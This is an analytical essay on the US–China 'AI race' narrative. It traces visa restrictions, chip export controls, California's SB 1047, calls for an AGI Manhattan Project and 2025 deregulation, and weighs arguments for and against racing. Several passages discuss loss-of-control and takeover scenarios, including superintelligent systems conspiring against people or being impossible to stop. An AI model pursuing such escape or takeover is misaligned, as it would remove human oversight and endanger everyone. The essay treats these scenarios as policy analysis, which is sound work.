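Ding feared that talk of a new technological cold war could become a "self fulfilling prophecy". He cited an official at a Washington think tank who had recommended that America suspend all scientific and technical cooperation with China. Ding thought this would hurt American companies and remove a way to build trust. During the Cold War, American and Soviet physicists met at the Pugwash conferences, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that their private conversations helped reduce tension. If he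 is right, cancelling a conference can harm both research and safety.

Pascal and Hwang also worried about more than slow progress, warning that rivalry between great powers could end in catastrophic conflict. They wanted official talks with China and Russia about AI in the control of nuclear weapons. They did not oppose all competition, since they thought America should stay ahead in military AI.

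Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, wrote in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre of CNAS quotes the line in his 2021 Texas National Security Review essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Roff's claim is about accuracy, and critics can accept it whether or not they fear a catastrophe.

Scharre went furthest, writing in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was the belief in a race, rather than falling behind, because that belief might lead everyone to rush unsafe AI systems into use. His 2021 essay begins by denying that an arms race exists. Michael Wallace, whose study of arms races and war set off a long debate, expected military spending in an arms race to grow by more than 10% a year, against a normal 4% to 5%. One estimate put American military spending on AI at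 $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of the defence budget. This share can't be compared directly with Wallace's growth rates, but even doubling such a small sum would barely change total spending. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described militaries as competing to adopt AI best.

He then argued that armed forces can still hurry dangerously. His main example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Because of schedule pressure, testers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

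The Osprey shows that haste can kill, but the pressure came from a budget, not a foreign rival. Scharre's claim that a perceived race would have the same effect is plausible but was untested when he made it. He also saw pressure against haste, because commanders want weapons that work and that they can control. He advised governments to avoid claiming that there is an AI arms race. Five years later, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

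The remaining part of the missed-opportunity view, that catastrophe is unlikely, depended a lot on the state of AI at the time. Toner said in 2019 that machine-learning systems were easy to fool and poorly suited to battlefields. She found the prospect of machines with general reasoning ability interesting weekend reading, but her job was to help officials with decisions they would soon face. Those were sensible judgements about the systems of 2019, which were far weaker than today's.

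### What happened to scientists after 2018

While these critics were writing, the American government began to treat scientific ties with China as a security problem. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, identified 77 cases, only about a quarter of which included a charge of economic espionage. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme a month later and acknowledged that many people saw it as biased.

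In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, began pressing universities to investigate scientists with undeclared foreign ties.

The government also tightened visas. In June 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing to one-year visas. In May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that supported China's policy of merging military and civilian technology. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) estimated in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* that this ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year.

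Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, examined the NIH investigations using the publications of more than 100,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries, to exclude changes that affected both groups, such as a general fall in travel. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the others, especially when the measure included citations to their papers. The decline was steepest in fields that had relied most on NIH money and on work with China.

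Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) looked at more fields in *Building a Wall Around Science*, using CVs and publication records. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. More of both groups went to other English-speaking countries, as Toner had predicted. Scientists in China cited American work less, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6%, but the average productivity of scientists in China did not change.

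Some Chinese researchers did lose out. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, studied Chinese scientists who had American co-authors before the China Initiative. The average quality of their papers fell after it began, and the most productive scientists suffered most. The national average could still have stayed the same, because most scientists in China had no American co-authors.

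The evidence on departures is less certain. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Publication records show that departures of such scientists rose by about 75% after the China Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures were already increasing, and China was offering returning scientists good jobs and well-equipped laboratories.

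Overall, political tension did measurable but moderate damage to research. Some of it hurt the United States rather than science, because a student who chooses Toronto over Boston still becomes a scientist. Lost partnerships and unread papers are better evidence that the world as a whole learned less.

### How much AI race talk contributed

Most of this damage probably had little to do with AI. The NIH investigations concerned medicine, and officials' fear of Chinese espionage predated talk of an AI race. In 2015, two years before China published its AI plan, the FBI arrested the physicist Xi Xiaoxing for allegedly sharing American technology with China. Prosecutors dropped the case within months. From 2018, the two governments were also fighting a trade war.

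Toner thought people in Washington mostly saw AI as part of a larger competition with China. She told the Future of Life Institute that American defence planners had recently shifted their focus from terrorism to China and Russia, and that this helped explain why Chinese AI had become so prominent. On that account, the wider rivalry produced both the AI race talk and the restrictions. Years later she told Wiblin that officials had backed chip export controls without agreeing on their purpose, because hurting China was one of the few things they could agree on.

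The visa rules are a better candidate. Robotics is close to AI, and AI was prominent in American worries about China's merging of military and civilian research. But the government was also worried about aircraft, missiles and factory technology. None of the studies separates the effect of AI race talk from that of the wider dispute. One could test this directly by checking whether AI researchers with Chinese partners lost more after 2018 than, say, chemists with Chinese partners.

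Figures for AI alone show less disruption than the missed-opportunity view might suggest. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. Growth slowed to 2.1% in 2021, the lowest rate of the period, though the pandemic was also keeping researchers apart. The two countries still worked together on AI more than any other pair.

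The location of leading researchers changed faster. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, covers researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth, 59% worked in the United States in 2019 and 42% in 2022. The share working in China rose from 11% to 28% between those years, and the share with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%. China was therefore training many more of these researchers, and the share working there would probably have grown even if America had welcomed everyone.

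### Rivalry also brings in money

Defenders of race talk can answer that it brings in money for research, as it did after Sputnik. Kania rejected the phrase "arms race" but hoped that concern about China would "motivate productive responses", because Americans had taken their lead for granted. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, warned that China could overtake the United States. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Race talk can even support immigration, as the commission also wanted to offer permanent residence to foreigners who earned American doctorates in science and technology.

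Congress accepted the argument about China but not all of the advice. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, mostly to make chips in America, and authorised large increases for research. An authorisation only sets a limit, and Congress has to approve the money separately. For 2024 the act authorised $15.65 billion for the National Science Foundation, but Congress provided $9.06 billion. Toner had called easier immigration for AI researchers an obvious step if one ignored the politics. The House of Representatives voted to exempt foreigners with advanced scientific degrees from the annual limits on permanent residence, but Congress left this out of the final act for political reasons.

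This outcome partly supports both sides. Without fear of China, Congress would probably have spent much less on chip factories, so race talk did bring in money. But that money went more readily to buildings than to researchers, which fits Ding's complaint about visible projects. The extra money could still outweigh a 2% to 6% fall in the productivity of one group of scientists, so critics who say the framing slows progress overall have to count its benefits too.

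### Whether slower AI would be a loss

The missed-opportunity view assumes that faster progress is better, and many AI researchers are not sure of that. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 738 people who had published at two leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Only about 17% of those invited took part, and nobody has a reliable method for making such forecasts. But if the risk is close to that size, a delay that gives people time to reduce it could be very valuable.

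Katja Grace, who led the survey, made the case for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argued that people had dismissed the idea too quickly, partly because they assumed countries were bound to race. If the winner is likely to lose control of its own AI, even a selfish country gains little by winning.

A small reduction in risk can offset the losses from a modest delay. Suppose again that race talk costs $30 billion in lost benefits. If the resulting delay lowered the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points, the expected saving would also be $30 billion. With any larger reduction, race talk would have produced a net benefit, though an unintended one.

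Restrictions aimed at a rival are a poor way to slow AI. They push some researchers to other countries, where the work continues, and they hinder safety research as much as other research. They also make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to discuss dangers they share. Less open publication might keep risky methods from spreading, but outsiders would find it harder to check a company's safety claims.

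Losing talent can also make a race closer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a 60% chance of disaster. If restrictions sent enough researchers to the rival to cut that lead to 0.15, the chance would rise to 70%. The model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether slower progress would make up for the narrower lead.

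## Race arguments enter American AI policy, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the American government, which had already restricted visas for some Chinese students and scientists, restricted exports of the chips that Chinese companies use to train AI. Over the next two years, opponents of a Californian AI safety bill also invoked a race with China, and official advisers recommended that the United States build AGI first. Because people debated these measures as AI policy, they are better evidence of how race talk affects policy than the visa restrictions are.

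### The chip controls

The rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and the US government said it would normally refuse one. They also covered machines for making advanced chips, and Americans needed a licence to help China's most advanced chip factories. The chip rules applied to chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed mattered because training a large model means linking thousands of chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, soon sold Chinese customers a version of its chip with a slower connection. The government extended the rules to such chips in October 2023 and tightened them again in 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the 2022 controls as a decisive shift because they covered the computing power behind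 advanced AI in general, while earlier restrictions had focused on particular companies.

The Commerce Department, which issued the rules, justified them by saying that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and to abuse human rights. A government could hold this view without believing in a race, since few countries willingly sell a rival the parts for its weapons. Three weeks earlier, however, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a reason that did depend on how far ahead America was. He said the country had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

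Some officials were probably also thinking about AGI. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the controls to a few people who had worked together at the research centre CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers had written the 2013 model of an AI race. But the controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer reports that senior officials became much more worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Fear of losing a race to AGI therefore explains the later tightening better than it explains the original rules.

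Washington would probably have restricted some chips anyway. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputer centres that it linked to nuclear weapons research, and from 2019 it cut off the telecoms company Huawei. But officials would have had less reason to block chips for ordinary Chinese data centres if they had not believed that a lead in AI mattered greatly. The data-centre restrictions are the clearest case in these years of a belief about an AI race changing policy. It is harder to say whether they made the world more dangerous. In the 2013 model, slowing the rival reduces the risk by widening the leader's lead, but any resulting rise in hostility increases the risk.

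### China and California's safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could help cause a disaster, such as a major cyberattack, and to keep the ability to shut the model down. According to Transformer, it was the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release.

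The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the California bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that Chinese global dominance was the greatest risk AI posed. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that rules affecting national security should come from the federal government. Not every company worried about China opposed the bill. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter chip controls on China, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

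The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. He did not mention China. Opponents had also argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly and would burden academic research. The lobbying is well documented, but its effect is not, and Newsom might have vetoed the bill even if nobody had raised China.

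### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further than either the chip rules or the lobbyists. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations. In the first, MeriTalk reports, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The Commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

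Fear of a German bomb helped start the original Manhattan Project, but the Commission's critics soon complained that it had offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese effort to build AGI. The Commission did call the United States and China "neck and neck", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but it was describing several important technologies, some led by one country and the rest by the other.

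Axios (2025) described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, when neither Congress nor the new Trump administration planned to regulate AI much. Congress nevertheless did not create the proposed programme before Biden left office. The proposal had no immediate effect on policy, but shows that a government body had accepted the most extreme version of the race.

The comparison dates back to at least 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

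### Who promoted the race, and what they gained

Transformer's investigation draws heavily on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. One of the co-authors also wrote the investigation, so the two count as a single body of evidence. Both trace how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues also cite the study for the claim that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

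In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company, said that either America or its adversaries would own AI, and Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

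These figures show what the speakers stood to gain, but not whether their speeches won the money. The armed forces might have bought Scale's and Palantir's products without any talk of China, and military interest in AI was growing in many countries. Showing influence would require evidence that an official changed a budget or awarded a contract because of the race argument.

The best evidence of influence concerns the chip controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the government imposed them the following year. Matheny had worked for that commission before he joined the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave money to two other institutions that Transformer considers influential, CSET and the RAND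 Corporation. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million, and it is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

The recommendation, the appointments and the grants are all on record, but the claim that officials would have decided differently without them is an inference. The profit motive also doesn't explain the controls well, because they cost Nvidia sales and the company has opposed them. Many of their supporters seem to have been sincerely worried about AGI or the Chinese military. Profit is a better explanation for the campaign against SB 1047, since the companies that complained about China would have had to pay for the tests.

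This difference may explain why researchers disagree about where the framing came from. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of technology companies, says that people with industry motives have been the main users of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s and have used it to resist regulation. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) instead attributes the related talk of an AI cold war largely to state actors and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. Both groups could have used the same story for different purposes, as industrialists and admirals did in Jack Snyder's theory of exaggerated threats.

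### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

An argument can be correct even if the person making it profits from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* and soon afterwards started an investment fund based on its predictions. Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to promote his forecasts, but it also shows that he and his investors were willing to bet money on them.

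Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected progress to speed up so much once AI could do AI research that a lead of a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The country with the better systems could then, he thought, defeat any other, including one with nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity to stay ahead.

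Aschenbrenner warned that superintelligent systems might eventually conspire against people unless researchers solved alignment. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could pause to work on the problem, while one that was level with its rival would not dare. Once America was clearly going to win, he thought, it could offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology and common safety rules. He thought China would agree because it could no longer win, and he hoped the offer would prevent a last desperate attack.

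The 2013 race model supports part of this argument, since a leader with a wider lead can take more precautions. But if a few months could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, a leader will find it hard to give up part of its lead for safety. A country that is six months ahead and devotes four of them to alignment has only two left. If its leaders think two months might be too few, they will keep building. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington could frighten Beijing into accepting such a deal, or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences if it refused.

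### Sullivan's managed competition

Jake Sullivan defended a more limited rivalry, usually called managed competition. In a 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs, he and Kurt Campbell, later one of Biden's senior advisers on Asia, argued that the United States could not end its rivalry with China and should aim to coexist with it. In office, Sullivan promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few militarily important technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. He also thought that intense competition required intense diplomacy to prevent an unintended war.

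American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Commission published its call for a race to AGI three days later. Race talk had not made cooperation impossible, which is evidence against the strongest form of the view that it does real harm.

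The two halves of the policy still interfered with each other. A government that wants as large a lead as possible will keep finding more technologies to restrict, and the chip rules expanded in each of the next two years. In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke note that some American experts blame the controls for making it harder to work with China on AI governance. The agreement on nuclear weapons was also easy to reach, because neither government wanted to let AI decide whether to use them. The two countries made no similar agreement about building superintelligence.

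### Kreps's case for speed

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes conflicting views on whether fast progress is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks slow progress could be worse. In her view, the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are.

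She starts from the security dilemma, which she thinks is most dangerous when governments can't judge a rival's abilities or intentions and may strike early for fear of falling behind. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in private code and data. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for a fatal mistake.

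Kreps also thinks AGI could help keep the peace. A government could use it to work out how a blockade might affect an opponent's economy, or how the opponent might interpret a troop movement. If rivals ran simulations with shared assumptions and formats, they might reach similar forecasts even if they distrusted each other.

Kreps's argument depends on openness. She assumes that governments and companies can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each is using. She concedes that a country that shares this information could lose out to one that hides it. She also objects to treating AGI as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. She therefore defends fast development more than she defends arms-race framing, which makes the openness she needs less likely.

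Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the next chapter that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Some had once held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported only days or weeks of outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that better testing methods saved some of the time. But he notes that companies still released models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, which better methods alone wouldn't explain. His examples concern rivalry between companies, so they don't show that talk of China caused the haste.

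### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the most direct reply to Aschenbrenner. It starts by accepting his view of superintelligence, then argues that if the assumptions behind a race are true, racing is a terrible idea.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival that believed this would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. America could avoid this danger if the rival didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no opponent to race. America could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large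 to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America had no time for safety.

But a threatened state does not always attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In the RAND collection, James Fearon also doubts the assumption itself, because he thinks decoys, mobile launchers and other countermeasures would preserve nuclear deterrence even against a country with AGI. If he is right, the case for racing is weaker and the danger of a preventive war is smaller. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders might still strike if they wrongly believed a rival was about to gain such an advantage.

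Advocates of racing also assume that America could keep its lead. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and Chinese spies might steal a finished model, which would remove much of the lead with little effort. If American security were good enough to prevent such theft, China would have more reason to attack.

Another assumption is that the winner would control what it built. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI could give a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, because rivals could match gradual progress. Sudden improvement would also leave researchers the least time to check that their methods of control still worked, and a system strong enough to defeat the world's armies would be very hard to stop if those methods failed. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

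Many supporters of an AI race want to protect liberal democracy from China. Katzke and Futerman share that aim but argue that a few people in a company or government would control the winning system. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also help those people carry out a coup at home.

The last assumption is that rivals cannot trust each other enough to stop. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. The table shows one state's payoffs, using their numbers. Their own table appears to swap the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that raced.

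| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back gives an expected payoff of 10*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/9.

A state with these payoffs should hold back even if it sees only a 12% chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections would only have to be reasonably likely to catch cheating.

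The result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. A government that expected to win safely might value that outcome at 12 instead of 2, and would then prefer to race whatever its rival did. If both governments thought this way, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races even though both would be better off if neither did. Aschenbrenner's optimism about a comfortable lead raises the payoff, while Katzke and Futerman's three dangers lower it.

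Katzke and Futerman are also hopeful that compliance with an agreement could be checked. They admit that controlling AI in general would be nearly impossible, because military and civilian systems are so similar. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because of its enormous data centres and to remain separate from the rest of the economy until it is finished. That separation seems doubtful when companies pursue superintelligence by improving the models they sell to the public. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed the framework that Katzke and Futerman use to judge when arms control works. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", where inspectors would have to see too many military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisable.

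Beliefs about the rival can matter more than any of these numbers. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it had put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5%, it would have held back. Race talk could change this decision by making officials overestimate how determined China is.

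### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that they do overestimate it. His main reason, according to passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He says that the strong version of the story, in which the first country to reach superintelligence gains lasting dominance, comes almost entirely from the West. Many of those who tell it benefit from the investment and light regulation it encourages. He does not dismiss superintelligence and thinks it plausible that a leading country could one day make its advantage permanent, but he claims that China was not pursuing that goal when Americans began to say it was.

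Chinese plans mostly support his view. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to steam power, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that current methods will be enough to reach AGI.

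A secret programme might not appear in public plans. But the methods that American companies use require huge numbers of chips in a few places, and Transformer found no sign that Beijing was gathering the country's computing power for such an effort. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have also released some of the world's best models for anyone to download, which is further evidence against a secret race.

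Spending shows the same difference in scale. The state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of finance over five years for AI and robotics, but this covers many ordinary uses, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

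Company aims are better evidence for a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Chinese researchers disagree more than Americans about how to build it, and several prominent ones think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Even so, companies can race when their government doesn't, and the government could decide to back them quickly if one made a breakthrough.

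The shortage of chips makes this evidence harder to interpret. Perhaps China concentrates on cheap, practical AI because it cannot buy enough hardware to compete for AGI, in which case the export controls have worked as their supporters hoped. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's approach suits a country with strong industry and plenty of industrial data. Transformer adds that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money to risk. But in 2015, seven years before the controls, China published a similar plan for spreading the internet through its economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also sees little change in how Chinese leaders have thought about AI over the past six years. China's approach probably reflects both preference and scarcity.

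Chinese companies have wanted more chips than Washington allowed. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to a news report cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman of a House committee on China called such smuggling "a pervasive threat". But companies need the same chips to run shopping assistants and factory software as they do to pursue AGI.

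Some analysts still think there is a race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind and wants everyone else to slow down while it tries to catch up. If so, China would be competing hard, whatever was in its plans. But by Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a Manhattan Project would be justified only if China were trying to reach superintelligence first, which is different from trying to catch up in AI.

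The evidence up to 2026 fits a serious competition over technology, in which some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI and the Chinese government is more interested in practical uses. American policy may be making that competition fiercer, and China's behavior shows signs of a security dilemma. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) observes that Chinese policymakers now have strong reasons to make all their own chips and get more out of each one. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, so American export controls strengthened an existing aim. In April 2026, according to Zhang (2026), DeepSeek released its V4 model as part of Beijing's push for AI that doesn't depend on foreign hardware or software. Days later the Chinese government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China. Chinese authorities had already advised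 leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States.

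## Race arguments against regulation in 2025

President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Over the next six months, his administration cited the race with China as a reason to avoid regulating AI in the United States, including in the states, and in Europe. Some of its efforts to prevent regulation succeeded and others failed, so we can look for cases where the argument made a difference.

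### The repeal, DeepSeek and the Paris speech

Biden's October 2023 order required companies to tell the government about safety tests on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order, ending that requirement, and three days later told officials to change other policies that might hold back AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the White House's explanation that Biden's "onerous" rules would threaten American leadership in technology.

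Trump would almost certainly have revoked the order even without a race. The Republican Party had promised to do so in its July 2024 platform, citing "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as lost innovation. He also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that day, most of them unrelated to technology.

Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Abiri writes that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost $6 million to train, compared with roughly $100 million for American rivals, though DeepSeek had probably spent much more on development overall. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips.

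That day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke a Biden order that "hamstrung American AI companies". He added that Biden had not asked whether China would restrict its own companies, and that "obviously" it would not. But Trump had revoked the order before R1 caused any alarm in Washington, and China did regulate AI. Since 2023 it had required security assessments for chatbots and similar public services. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

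Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were describing R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment". He used the alarm to call for both parties to do more work on AI, while Sacks used it to defend deregulation.

Liu and Widder compared the dominant ways four groups described DeepSeek and the equipment behind it in the months after R1's release: the American government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and users of Reddit and of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a slower chip for China that complied with the 2022 export controls. A House committee saw R1 as evidence that the controls were leaking. Xinhuanet called the same chips proof that an American blockade had failed and that sanctions only pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software,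 while Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price.

Liu and Widder describe a loop in which officials claim that there is a race, use the claim to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and then cite these as proof of the race. With chips, the controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and American officials took the result as a reason for more controls. With data centres, the belief that better AI needs ever more computing power justifies building them, and the finished buildings then seem to confirm the belief. R1 should have weakened that belief because it used much less computing power than people had assumed its American rivals needed. American officials responded that efficient Chinese models made faster construction more important.

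The officials' response was not necessarily circular, because chips become more valuable if each can do more useful work, and buying more of them may then be sensible. Companies had also planned to spend heavily before the panic. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to put up to $500 billion into American data centres. Liu and Widder's comparison is good evidence that officials in both countries used one model to support what they already believed, but weaker evidence that their words caused the spending. The users of two websites also don't represent the public in either country.

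On 11 February Vice President Vance made this argument at an AI summit in Paris, warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and telling European governments not to form partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China and dozens of other countries supported. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

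Some of Vance's reasons for opposing European rules did not depend on China. He complained that European governments were burdening American technology companies, a trade dispute older than the AI race. The declaration's language about inclusion and sustainability also conflicted with the administration's politics at home. The United States was therefore unlikely to sign even without talk of a race.

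### The ban on state laws and the Action Plan

In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House suggestions for its planned AI strategy. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on the most advanced models.

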